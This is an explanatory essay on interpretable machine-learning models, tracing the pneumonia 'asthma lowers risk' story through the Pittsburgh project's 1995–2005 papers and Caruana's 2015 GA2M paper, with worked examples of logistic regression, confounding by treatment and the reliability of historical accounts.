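# When Reading a Model's Rules Stopped Its Use: The Pneumonia Asthma Rule, Amazon's Recruiting Tool and Similar Cases

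## What it means for a model to be stopped because someone read it

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a patient will die, a borrower will repay, or an applicant will make a good employee. Developers rarely write the estimating procedure by hand. They give an algorithm many past cases with known outcomes, and it adjusts the procedure until the estimates match those outcomes as closely as it can. The procedure may predict well and still contain something absurd, because nothing in this process checks whether it makes sense to people who know the field.

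Organisations drop models for many reasons, including cost and poor accuracy. Less commonly, people say that an organisation abandoned or changed a model because somebody read what it had learned and found a fault. Two widely told stories of this kind concern a pneumonia model from the 1990s that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk and an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

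People who argue for readable models use such stories as evidence. In a keynote talk, the Microsoft researcher Rich Caruana (2017) said the asthma pattern was discovered because people could read the rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) suggests a possible mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy a black box if a readable model performed equally well. A black box here is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin grants that readable models can take more expert time to build and that companies could lose the profits they make from secrecy. Whether the mandate would be worth these drawbacks depends partly on how often reading a model changes what an organisation does with it.

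### Rules, coefficients and curves

A *transparent model* is one whose learned parts a person can read directly. Those parts may be if-then rules, numerical weights or curves.

Rules are the easiest to follow. Rudin prints a complete model that an algorithm learned from arrest records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
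- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that takes more than 130 factors. A reader can object to the list without any statistics, because it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record.

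Regression models have weights in place of rules. Each input gets a number, its *coefficient*, and the model multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds up the results, together with a fixed starting number. Call the total *s*. The sign of a coefficient shows the direction of its effect: a positive one raises the prediction and a negative one lowers it. Since *s* can be any number at all, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, logistic regression (the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes) converts one into the other with this formula, in which *e* is a constant, about 2.718:

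p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −2 gives 12%, and +2 gives 88%. The probability never reaches 1, however large the total.

Another of Rudin's examples shows the arithmetic at work. It is a points system for the chance that someone will face arrest within three years of leaving prison. Release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds one point, release at 40 or older takes one away, and further points come from prior arrests. The published risks fit the formula if the starting number is −1. For three people with no prior arrests:

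| Age at release | Points | Total *s* | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −1 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 30 | 0 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 20 | +1 | 0 | 50.0% |

Most regression models have untidy coefficients such as 0.37, but the sum works in the same way.

A single coefficient for a variable like age makes every extra year count the same. A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, replaces each coefficient with a curve. The model looks up the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds the heights to the starting number, and puts the total through the logistic formula as before. (Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.) *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, fitted such a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model's age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about age 50, reaches zero around 70, and rises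 to +0.35 at 86. The starting number is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. If every other curve is at zero, the model predicts about an 8% chance of death for a patient of 40 and about 14% for a patient of 86.

A reader can question many details of curves like this. The researchers noticed a small jump in risk at 67, which they thought might reflect retirement, and a drop above 100, which they attributed to the very small number of patients that old. The heart-rate curve looked so odd that they went back to the data and found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. A person can also delete or redraw one curve without changing the others, which is how the researchers proposed to repair faults.

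Two variants of the GAM come up often. The *GA2M* adds terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader views as heat maps. The *explainable boosting machine* (EBM) is a widely used implementation that *InterpretML* (2019) introduced along with free software. EBM training cycles through the inputs one at a time, in very small steps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still presents the EBM as a leading readable model.

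Readable models can predict almost as well as unreadable ones. Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They measured each model's *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.752, their GA2M 0.783, and the best unreadable model 0.784.

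That same GA2M had more than 4,000 terms, though, and the paper examines only the six largest contributions for each of three patients. Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, concludes that no type of model is inherently readable, since a rule list can be too long for anyone to follow. He also warns that the sign of a coefficient can depend on the model's other inputs. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A surprising sign may therefore summarize the data accurately but mislead readers about how the world works.

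### Reading a model, testing it, and explaining it afterwards

*Inspection* here means reading a model's learned parts to find faults. *Outcome testing* means measuring the model's errors, or its results for different groups, without reading the parts. As Lipton points out, the standard measures need only the predictions and the true outcomes, so a tester can apply them to a model whose parts nobody can read. An employer could compare how often a hiring model shortlists men and women without knowing how the model works.

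Outcome testing can miss *confounding by treatment*, where a group looks low-risk in the data only because it received better care. Caruana and colleagues suspected this when their model gave a lower risk of death to patients with a history of chest pain, whom doctors may see sooner and treat more aggressively. A test on further patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because those patients also received the extra care and the model's low estimate for them would score as correct. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) argues that such a model is fine for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. The fault is a mismatch between the model and its use, which an accuracy score on old records does not measure.

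A *proxy*, an input that stands in for another, is harder to find by inspection. The name of a college, for example, can stand in for an applicant's sex, and someone scanning thousands of coefficients may miss it. Comparing the shortlisting rates of men and women would show the combined effect without anyone having to recognise a college name.

A *post-hoc explanation* is a separate method that estimates which inputs drove the output of a model that people cannot read directly. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes how a model works internally from how it behaved, and post-hoc explanations address the second. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) says the method is attractive because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Rudin objects that an explanation can never match the model everywhere, because if it did, people could discard the model and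 keep the explanation. Her example is the dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own simple model to the COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and concluded from this approximation, without reading COMPAS itself, that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

A company might drop a model because a post-hoc method found a real fault in it. That would show the method was useful, but it would give no reason to prefer transparent models, since the method worked on an opaque one.

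### Four questions

The claim that a model stopped because someone read it is really several claims, and a story can be right about some of them and wrong about others. It helps to ask:

1. Was the model transparent?
2. Did inspection find the fault?
3. Did that finding cause the decision to drop or change the model?
4. Would outcome testing or ordinary review have led to the same decision?

Whether a model is transparent depends on who is looking at it. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be readable if its owner published it. The model people read also may not be the model they dropped. In the pneumonia story, they read a list of rules and dropped a neural network, a type of model with too many weights for anyone to read.

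A complaint, a failed trial or a comparison of results can reveal a fault before anyone reads the model. People then read it to work out what caused a fault they already know about.

It is harder to show that reading a model caused its cancellation than to show that the reading came first. A fault in a transparent model is usually easy to fix by deleting a rule, setting a coefficient to zero or flattening a curve. So when an organisation finds such a fault and then scraps the whole project, the fault alone is a weak explanation, and one should look for others, such as a model that never predicted well. The fault could still be the reason, because one bad pattern may be a sign of others that nobody has spotted. Caruana gave this worry in his 2017 talk as a reason to distrust the neural network. But attributing a cancellation to this worry requires evidence that it influenced the people who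 made the decision.

Often we can only judge how likely it is that outcome testing or ordinary review (a doctor going through sample predictions, a lawyer asking what goes into the score) would have caught the fault if no one had read the model. It helps to know what tests the developers ran and whether outsiders without access to the model found the same fault. Even if testing would have caught it, the model may still have been stopped because someone read it. Reading would then have saved time or money without changing the result.

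### Which accounts deserve more weight

The best evidence on these questions is a *contemporaneous record*, a document from the time of the decision such as a memo, a set of minutes or a paper by the project team. A participant's own recollection is the next best, followed by anonymous sources in a news report. Retelling by people who were not there is the weakest.

The English judge Leggatt (2013), in *Evidence based on recollection*, advised trial judges in commercial cases to place little if any reliance on what witnesses remember of meetings, and to base their findings on documents and known facts. He argued that even honest witnesses are unreliable, because people rewrite a memory each time they retrieve it. They are worst at recalling what they used to believe, because they revise old beliefs to fit present ones. This is a problem for anyone who asks why a team dropped a model, since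 the answer consists largely of what people believed at the time.

Business research gives a rough measure of how unreliable later accounts can be. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, had chief executives report their firms' strategy and then, two years later, asked them what it had been. Of the later accounts, 58% disagreed with the earlier ones. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and found the problem less serious, provided that the researcher's measure is reliable enough. Neither paper concerns software, and two years is short compared with the gap in the 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues, which describes a decision from the mid-1990s.

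Documents can be unreliable too. Lord Justice Popplewell, in *Judging Truth from Memory*, thinks that courts may now undervalue recollection, and he points out that a note can record a mistaken memory within hours of the event. Minutes can also leave out the reason for a decision, which often came up in discussion. EGOS (2014), a set of conference slides on historical research into organisations, warns that minutes may list the main points and omit the discussion around them.

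Anonymous sources rank below named ones mainly because the reader cannot judge them. The news agency Reuters's 2008 handbook called them "the weakest sources" and told journalists to weigh a source's track record, position and motive. Reuters' later *Standards & Values* is milder and prefers a named source "in most circumstances". The reporter nearly always knows who an anonymous source is, as the Online News Association's *Confidential sources* explains. People also have good reasons for staying anonymous. Ashford-Grooms (2025), an editor at the American broadcaster NPR, mentions the fear of losing a job. An unnamed engineer may know more about the events than anyone else in the story.

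Even a well-informed, honest source can leave it unclear why a model was stopped. An engineer might accurately remember finding a bad coefficient in March and hearing in June that the project was over. But saying that the coefficient ended the project is a claim about the managers' reasons, and the engineer may not have been at the meeting where they decided. The engineer may have inferred the connection and, over the years, come to remember it as fact. Naming the engineer would make the account easier to check, but it would not show that the engineer knew the managers' reasons.

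Retellings that all go back to one account add no evidence, however many there are. The ranking also applies to individual statements more than to whole documents. For example, the 2015 pneumonia paper is a record from the time of the model that Caruana and colleagues built for it, but a much later account of why an earlier team decided not to use a neural network.

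## The pneumonia study in its own papers, 1995 to 2005

That earlier team was the Cost-Effective Health Care project, a group of doctors and machine-learning researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. Three papers its members published while the work was under way, in 1995, 1997 and 2005, describe what they built and what they planned to do with it. Caruana co-wrote the second and third.

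### Choosing patients to treat at home

The group wanted to lower the cost of medical care, and pneumonia was an obvious disease to study. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, put the number of American hospital admissions for the disease in 1987 at more than 900,000 and the cost at over $3 billion. Patients with mild cases could recover at home, where care is cheaper and most people are more comfortable. A model that estimated the risk of death might help doctors identify these patients.

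In a 1995 conference paper, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues imagined that a doctor who was unsure about a patient would consult the model. Ideally, the model would need only a few findings, and the doctor could do the arithmetic on paper.

The data came from MediQual, a company that compared hospitals' death rates. Its staff went through medical records and coded more than 250 findings per patient. The team used MediQual's records on 14,199 adults with pneumonia who were discharged from 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. They left out people with HIV and people who had been in hospital during the previous week. They trained the models on a random 70% of the patients (9,847 people) and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died in hospital.

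Clinical experts on the project then chose 46 variables that might affect survival. One of them was whether the patient had asthma.

In a note under the list of variables, Cooper and colleagues explain that the database held a zero both when a finding was in its normal range and when the medical record didn't mention it. This accounts for the odd heart-rate curve in the 2015 paper. Inspecting the model did reveal the problem, but so would reading the note, which by then had been in print for eighteen years in a paper that Caruana co-wrote.

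The same coding applies to asthma, so a "no" can mean that the patient didn't have asthma or that nobody wrote it down. The list also includes a count of how many of ten diseases, including asthma, each patient had. A model that never uses the asthma variable can therefore still get some information about asthma from the count.

The outcome was whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days. The researchers counted discharged and transferred patients as alive. Every patient in the data had received hospital care, so the models could only learn who survives pneumonia with hospital treatment.

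### How the rule learner worked

The rule learner consisted of two programs. The first, RL, searched the training patients for if-then rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death". It scored each rule by how often the rule was right and wrong, taking into account how common each outcome was, and kept only rules that scored above a threshold and covered at least one new patient. The team ran RL at four thresholds and pooled the results, which gave 738 rules.

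The second program, the Optimizer or OP, chose a subset of them. Its designers first had to decide what a good subset was, and accuracy was a poor guide. In the test group 451 of 4,352 patients died, so a model that called everybody low-risk would be right 89.6% of the time and would be no use to anyone. Ambrosino and colleagues instead put a price on each kind of error. Let *c* be the price of calling a patient low-risk who then dies, when the price of calling a survivor high-risk is 1. The cost of a rule set is then

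cost = (*c* × deaths among "low-risk" patients + survivors among "high-risk" patients) / all patients

For a given *c*, OP rated every rule on the training patients and put the strongest first. It then rated the remaining rules again, giving more weight to patients the chosen rule had misclassified, and added the best one. Once it had ordered all the rules this way, it tried the empty list, then the first rule alone, then the first two, and so on, and kept the list with the lowest cost. If rules disagreed about a patient, OP added up the strengths on each side and chose the side with the larger total. It classified a patient as high-risk if the totals tied or no rule applied.

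Raising *c* made the rule sets more cautious. These are some of the results on the test patients:

| Price *c* | Patients called low-risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 (98.9%) | 422 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 (67.2%) | 88 | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 (34.9%) | 15 | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 (6.6%) | 1 | 16.9% |

The most accurate rule set classified 422 of the 451 patients who died as low-risk. The doctors on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. The rules reached that rate when the error penalty was set to about 30, but they then classified fewer than half of all patients correctly.

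For the 1997 comparison, Cooper and colleagues used six of these rule sets, each of which classified a different share of patients as low-risk. The sets had between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. Each rule is easy to read, but a doctor who wanted to know why the model classified a patient as low-risk would have to find every rule that applied and compare their strengths. Deleting one bad rule might change nothing if other rules led to the same prediction.

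Both papers illustrate the format with the same example: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict survival. Neither paper mentions a problem with this rule. In the project's own list of variables, normal oxygen starts at about 76 and the worst category is 59 or below, so the rule predicts survival for a 20-year-old with a reading of 50, which is in the worst category.

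That may well be accurate for patients in hospital, where staff can give them oxygen, but it would be a dangerous reason to send someone home. This looks like confounding by treatment, the same kind of fault as in the asthma rule.

The zeros may make the rule worse. If RL compared its threshold with the oxygen values as the database stored them, with normal oxygen recorded as zero, the rule would have applied only to young patients whose oxygen was abnormally low. The authors printed the rule to show what RL's output looked like, and nobody proposed treating patients by it. Still, it was printed in two publications, and a version with a threshold of 48 appeared again in 2005. Readers could have noticed the fault, but probably only if they considered using the rule to make decisions about patients.

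### Eight models with similar errors

Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods, including the rule learner. For each model, they took the 10% of patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then larger groups up to 60%, and counted how many in each group had died.

When seven of the eight models picked the safest tenth of patients, about 435 people, no more than two of those patients died. The eighth, a Bayesian network, couldn't pick out so small a group because it didn't use the patient's age. When each model picked the safest 30% or so, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. Across the whole range, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

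A difference of one percentage point is large when the target itself is 1%. Among the safest 30% of patients, it amounts to 13 deaths. But the test group was too small to show whether differences of this size were real. The team calculated that a future study would need between 27,419 and about 2.6 million test patients to tell logistic regression apart from another model, depending on the model.

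Some of the results may also make logistic regression look better than it was, because the researchers who built that model had screened its variables using all 14,199 patients, including the test group. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias, which also affects two other models that used the same variables. The neural network did well without this advantage. At every group size, the lowest error came from the network, logistic regression or a method called a mixture of experts.

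The models differed much more in size. Logistic regression used 20 of the 46 variables, along with nine products of two variables. The others were as follows, where a parameter is a number that the model has learned or, for the rule learner, a condition in a rule:

| Model | How it estimates survival | Variables | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected variables | Statistical tests pick the variables and a logistic regression weighs them | 9 | 10 |
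| Bayesian network | Holds probabilities for the variables most closely linked to death | 6 | 111 |
| Mixture of experts | Divides patients among four groups, each with its own estimate | 20 | 127 |
| Simple Bayes | Combines the findings as if they were unrelated to each other | 20 | 136 |
| Rule learner | Lets the rules that apply vote | 41 (average) | 475 (average) |
| Neural network | Passes weighted sums through eight intermediate units | 46 | about 600 |
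| Nearest neighbours | Counts the deaths among the 400 most similar past patients | 46 | 620,362 |

Model size mattered to the team because a model with few variables gives a busy clinician less to enter, and one with few parameters can be printed on a sheet of paper. The team had already made rough paper versions of the smallest regression and several other models, and planned to test their accuracy. They expected the need for paper models to decline as hospitals computerised their records, but thought the models might remain useful for teaching.

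Cooper and colleagues recommend a short, paper-based regression because it is easy to use. It is also easy to check for faults, but they don't give that as a reason.

They do raise the question of checking once, when they describe neural networks. They call the black-box nature of networks a weakness, because people cannot easily "inspect a trained network to see what it has learned". They add that it is difficult to put medical knowledge into a network when the training data lack it. So Caruana and his co-authors had published the worry behind the asthma story by 1997. They did not conclude that anyone should avoid networks, and in the discussion they suggest ways to improve the network, such as using another method to choose its variables.

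### Would the same patients do well at home?

The models predicted deaths in hospital, but the project aimed to identify patients who could safely stay out of hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote in 1995 that any model built from these data assumes that hospital patients with a very low death rate would not die more often at home. They also assumed that patients who were unlikely to die would do well in other ways, such as getting back to normal activity.

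Cooper and colleagues stated the first assumption separately in their discussion and explained why they needed it. Ideally, they wrote, researchers would randomly assign patients to home or hospital and compare the results. They rejected such a trial as unethical because it would probably send home some severely ill people who would have done better in hospital.

They proposed to randomise the doctors instead, giving only some of them the model's predictions when they decided where to treat a patient. If those doctors sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well, that would be evidence that the model was useful. The team also planned to build new models from a second set of records, which included patients treated at home.

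This is confounding by treatment, though the term isn't used, and the researchers recognized it without reading any model, by comparing where the data came from with what the model was for. Anyone who took the assumption seriously could then have asked which patients would violate it. Patients with asthma are a natural answer, because doctors watch them closely when they have pneumonia. A rule list could still have had an advantage over a paper's discussion section, because a rule that mentions asthma identifies the patients at risk and a general warning does not.

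The second set of records would have solved only part of the problem. Doctors choose whom to treat at home, so the people with asthma in the home group would probably be the mild cases. A trial that randomised doctors would avoid this weakness, but it would need enough patients with asthma to detect a difference.

### Asthma and the neural network in the project's papers

In the 1995 and 1997 papers, asthma appears only in the lists of variables. Neither paper has a rule about asthma, a doctor's objection to such a rule, or a decision against using a neural network.

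The missing asthma rule proves little, because the authors printed only two example rules and RL had produced 738. In 1997 they also published a table of the variables in each model, but they left out the rule learner because its six rule sets used different variables. Those sets used between 35 and 44 of the 46 variables, so there's a good chance that at least some included asthma. The neural network and the nearest-neighbour method used all 46, including asthma.

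Ambrosino's 1995 departmental report on rule selection, which Cooper and colleagues cite, is more likely to contain complete rule sets than a journal article. The group did go on to study the role of doctors. In *The use of physician domain knowledge*, Ambrosino and Buchanan (1999) examined how doctors' knowledge could improve rule learning.

The absence of any decision against neural networks is more informative, because the project kept publishing about them. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used the second set of records, which covered 2,287 patients at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of them treated at home. They trained 11 models on 1,601 of these patients and tested them on the other 686. A neural network came first, with an AUC of 0.863.

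This model was much harder to read than the 1997 network. It averaged the predictions of ten networks, each with 15,104 weights. While learning to predict a bad outcome, the networks also learned to predict more than twenty related facts, such as the length and cost of the hospital stay. A long stay usually means a sicker patient, so learning to predict the length of stay should help the networks predict a bad outcome. A second technique trained the networks to rank patients by risk, which is easier than estimating an exact probability for each. Cooper and colleagues credit both techniques to a 1996 paper by Caruana, Shumeet Baluja and Tom Mitchell.

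The rule learner scored 0.851 with only 35 rules, a far shorter set than those of 1997, and the authors found no statistically significant difference between this score and the network's. They had a transparent model that was about as good, but they chose the network for further analysis. They argued that researchers should seek the highest possible predictive performance because even small gains could save large sums. They estimated that each percentage point by which emergency departments reduced pneumonia admissions would save the United States $89 million a year. They don't discuss whether a doctor could understand the network or check what it had learned.

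Two of the variables in the 2005 paper record whether the patient had asthma and whether it had put the patient in intensive care during the past year. The network used both. The 35 rules, the logistic regression, which kept 102 variables, and the version of simple Bayes with variable selection used neither. Someone reading those three models would have found nothing about asthma to object to and could not have learned how the network treated it.

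The researchers had also changed what the models predicted, from death in hospital to a "dire outcome". This meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. They reasoned that a doctor deciding whether to admit someone cares about more than death, and 57% of the dire outcomes in the test group did not involve a death.

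The change probably also reduced the asthma problem. Under the old definition, a patient with asthma whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure counted as a survivor, and so as evidence that asthma was safe, whereas the new definition counted the same patient as having a dire outcome. The problem would not disappear entirely, because a patient who went to intensive care as a precaution and recovered without trouble would still look low-risk.

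The old assumption about home treatment remained. Doctors following the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home. Five of those 394 had dire outcomes. Doctors actually sent 280 home, and five of those also had dire outcomes. But 132 of the 394 were treated in hospital, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how those patients would have fared at home.

They wrote that only an experimental study could establish the network's effect on care and costs, but they did not propose a particular trial. They also wrote that the data the network needed might take another 10 to 15 years to appear in electronic records. These were the obstacles they gave to using it, and neither involved reading the model.

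None of this directly contradicts the 2015 account, since a researcher could refuse to try a neural network on patients in the mid-1990s and still help build a better one later. But nothing in the published record suggests that the project as a whole had turned against neural networks, and in 2005 Caruana co-authored a paper that favoured one.

### What doctors received

Doctors did get a model from this line of research, the Pneumonia Severity Index. Michael Fine, a physician and an author of all three papers, published it with other colleagues in 1997. According to Cooper and colleagues, it is based on a logistic regression and predicts death within 30 days from 20 facts about the patient. Its data, like the records in the 1997 comparison, came from 78 American hospitals.

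The index is a transparent model that a doctor can calculate by adding points. The other illnesses it counts are cancer, liver disease, congestive heart failure, cerebrovascular disease (such as stroke) and kidney disease. It leaves out asthma, so it treats asthma as neither protective nor dangerous. A young patient with severe asthma and otherwise good results would score as low-risk, and the doctor would have to notice the asthma separately.

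Fine and his colleagues checked the index on the 2,287 patients in the second set of records and found that it also predicted deaths well in that group. This was a better test than another sample of hospital patients, because some of these people had stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which clinicians had the output of a model that predicted death. They report that the approach reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. But the trial tested a complete treatment pathway, so its results don't show how much of the reduction came from the model.

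The neural network never had a comparable test. By 1997, when the index came out, the project had compared the network with logistic regression and found no reliable advantage for the network, which also needed 46 variables and a computer. A hospital could have preferred the index for those reasons alone, even if no one had read a rule about asthma.

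## The asthma rule as told since 2015

Caruana and colleagues opened their 2015 paper with an event that the pneumonia project's own papers do not mention. They report that the rule learner had produced the rule HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. They say the rule described the data correctly, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A doctor who used the rule to choose patients for home treatment would deny them that care.

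The neural networks were the most accurate models, and Caruana and colleagues describe them as strong candidates for a clinical trial, in which doctors would use the predictions for real patients. But the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, so the networks presumably had too, and nobody could read them to check. The networks were judged too risky, and the project went ahead with logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues write that "the decision was made", without saying who made it or when.

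The asthma problem alone didn't rule out the network, because the team knew of ways to fix it. They could have retrained the network without the patients with asthma, or without the asthma variable, or relabelled all those patients as deaths. But they worried that the network might contain other faults they hadn't found. Their example is pregnancy. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The project's 46 variables don't include pregnancy, so the network in the 1997 comparison could have learned this only indirectly, for instance through age and sex.

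The same paper later states more simply that the asthma pattern prevented clinical trials of the network. Most retellings follow this shorter version.

The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" says the team could easily correct this by changing the asthma weight to zero or to a positive number. So the team preferred logistic regression, even though it was slightly less accurate, because they could see and repair the fault. The paper doesn't say which logistic regression it means. The one in the project's 2005 paper and the Pneumonia Severity Index both leave asthma out, so neither had an asthma weight to correct.

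### What one coefficient can do

This made-up example shows how the fault arises. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care, where 5% of them die. If sent home, 20% of them would die, but the hospital has no record of this because it never sends them home. Among the other pneumonia patients, 11% die.

Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, which is the formula from the first section turned around: *s* = ln(p / (1 − p)). For the two groups this gives

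other patients: ln(0.11 / 0.89) = −2.09

patients with asthma: ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94

The asthma coefficient is the difference between them, −0.85. Suppose the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. The model predicts 5% for patients with asthma, so they go home, and 200 of every 1,000 of them die instead of 50.

The model looks accurate on the hospital's records, since it predicts 50 deaths per 1,000 patients with asthma and 50 occur. Correcting the asthma coefficient would make the model look worse. It would predict 110 deaths per 1,000 with the coefficient set to zero, and 200 with it set to +0.70, which gives the true risk at home. Caruana pointed out in his 2022 slides that a model gets a higher test score for learning patterns like this one.

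Real models have more inputs, which makes the repair harder. Consider a young patient with asthma whose other results are good, so that the total without the asthma term is −3.5:

| Asthma coefficient | Typical patient with asthma | Young patient with good results |
|---|---|---|
| −0.85 (as learned) | 5.0%, goes home | 1.3%, goes home |
| 0 (deleted) | 11.0%, stays | 2.9%, goes home |
| +0.70 (redrawn) | 20%, stays | 5.7%, goes home |

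Neither repair keeps the young patient in hospital. Reading the model shows doctors which number to change, but if they think this patient should stay, they have to use medical knowledge to choose a larger one, because the records contain nobody with asthma who stayed at home.

Removing the asthma variable before training is a worse repair, although the 2015 paper lists it as an option for the neural network. In the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) writes that removing such variables doesn't solve the problem. He recommends keeping them, reading what the model learned and then editing the model.

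The same made-up hospital shows why. Suppose it has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. Of these, 800 wheeze, as do 900 of the other 9,000. If the model's data includes wheezing but not asthma, 8.2% of wheezing patients die, compared with 10.9% of the rest, so the model treats wheezing as protective. The fault is smaller, but it also affects people who wheeze for other reasons, and checking the model for asthma would not reveal it. If asthma stays in the model, its coefficient accounts for the whole effect, the wheezing coefficient is zero, and one edit removes the fault. The real data included wheezing and chronic lung disease, as well as the count of diseases that includes asthma.

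### A model with 56 terms

The main purpose of the 2015 paper was to present a model that people could edit as easily as a logistic regression and that was as accurate as less readable methods. This was the GA2M, which has the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting number, the fⱼ are the curves and the fᵢⱼ are the heat maps. The algorithm fits the curves first and then freezes them. It then ranks the pairs of inputs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and adds the best ones. The pneumonia model had 46 inputs and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so it had 56 terms in all.

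The researchers trained the model 100 times on resampled sets of patients and averaged the results. They used the variation between runs to compute error bars for each curve, which help readers judge whether a bump is real.

Each term in the model averages zero over the training patients, so deleting the asthma term doesn't change their average score. The paper also graphs yes-or-no inputs such as asthma, partly because some users are less comfortable with numbers.

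On the test patients, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Much of the gain over logistic regression seems to come from the GA2M's curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had set in the 1990s for variables such as age, and when the researchers gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. They also write that the old neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put it level with the GA2M, but their table of results doesn't include a neural network.

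A careful reader could go through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, and the researchers found their examples that way. Their model for hospital readmissions had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, which would take more than 74 hours to read at one minute per term. "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" accepts that nobody can examine so many terms carefully and suggests sorting them by importance. One suggested measure is the largest effect a term can have on any patient, which would catch a term that matters greatly to a few people.

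For each of its three sample patients, the paper shows the six terms that raise the risk most. This helps a doctor see why a patient has a high score, but it would hide a fault like the asthma term, which lowers the score. To find such a fault, the doctor would need to look at the terms that lower the risk most, especially for patients with a low predicted risk.

### Two inputs with the wrong names

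Reading a curve also requires knowing what its input is. The 2015 paper and Cooper and colleagues' 1997 paper both list the 46 inputs for the same 14,199 patients, but two of the names differ. The 1997 paper lists "pleuritic chest pain" and systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading), while the 2015 paper lists "history of chest pain" and diastolic blood pressure (the lower number).

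The 1997 list is probably right. The team that prepared the data wrote it, and it gives the range of values for each input. One of the two rules the project printed also uses systolic pressure. The 1997 team stored every systolic pressure of 91 or more as zero, which fits the 2015 blood-pressure graph, where the axis marks stop at 80.

The wrong name for chest pain matters because Caruana and his co-authors built an explanation on it. They suspected confounding by treatment, as with asthma. In the 2017 abstract, Caruana adds that patients with a history of chest pain presumably pay attention to their breathing and are already in contact with doctors. This makes sense for someone with a long-standing heart complaint, but pleuritic pain is a sharp pain on breathing in that pneumonia itself can cause, so a patient who has it may never have seen a doctor about their chest before.

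Pleuritic pain might also go with a lower risk of death for other reasons. The pain may send people to hospital sooner. Patients too ill or confused to describe their pain may also have a "no" in the records, since the database stored a missing answer as "no". In that case the term would partly identify patients well enough to talk, and deleting it could make the model worse at choosing whom to send home. The authors did say they would remove or edit the term only if further investigation supported their suspicion.

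The mistake may have come from the original list, where Cooper and colleagues put pleuritic chest pain under the heading "patient-history findings". A medical history includes what the patient says about the present illness, but someone copying the list might easily take "history" to mean the past.

The blood-pressure mistake affects the interpretation less, since a very low pressure is dangerous on either measure. But it could lead to a bad edit. The 2015 paper gives 60 to 80 as the normal diastolic range. Flattening the curve across that range would make the model treat a systolic pressure of 70 as normal, although the project's doctors had put 70 in the second-worst of their five categories.

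In a paper that argues for reading models, experienced researchers interpreted two of the model's curves under the wrong names. The wrong names affected the explanations and the possible repairs, but not the model's calculations or test score.

### From "certainly" to "probably"

The 2015 paper states as a fact that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. The data could not have shown this, because none of the 46 inputs describes treatment or intensive care. They describe the patient's condition during the first 48 hours, and the outcome records only whether the patient died.

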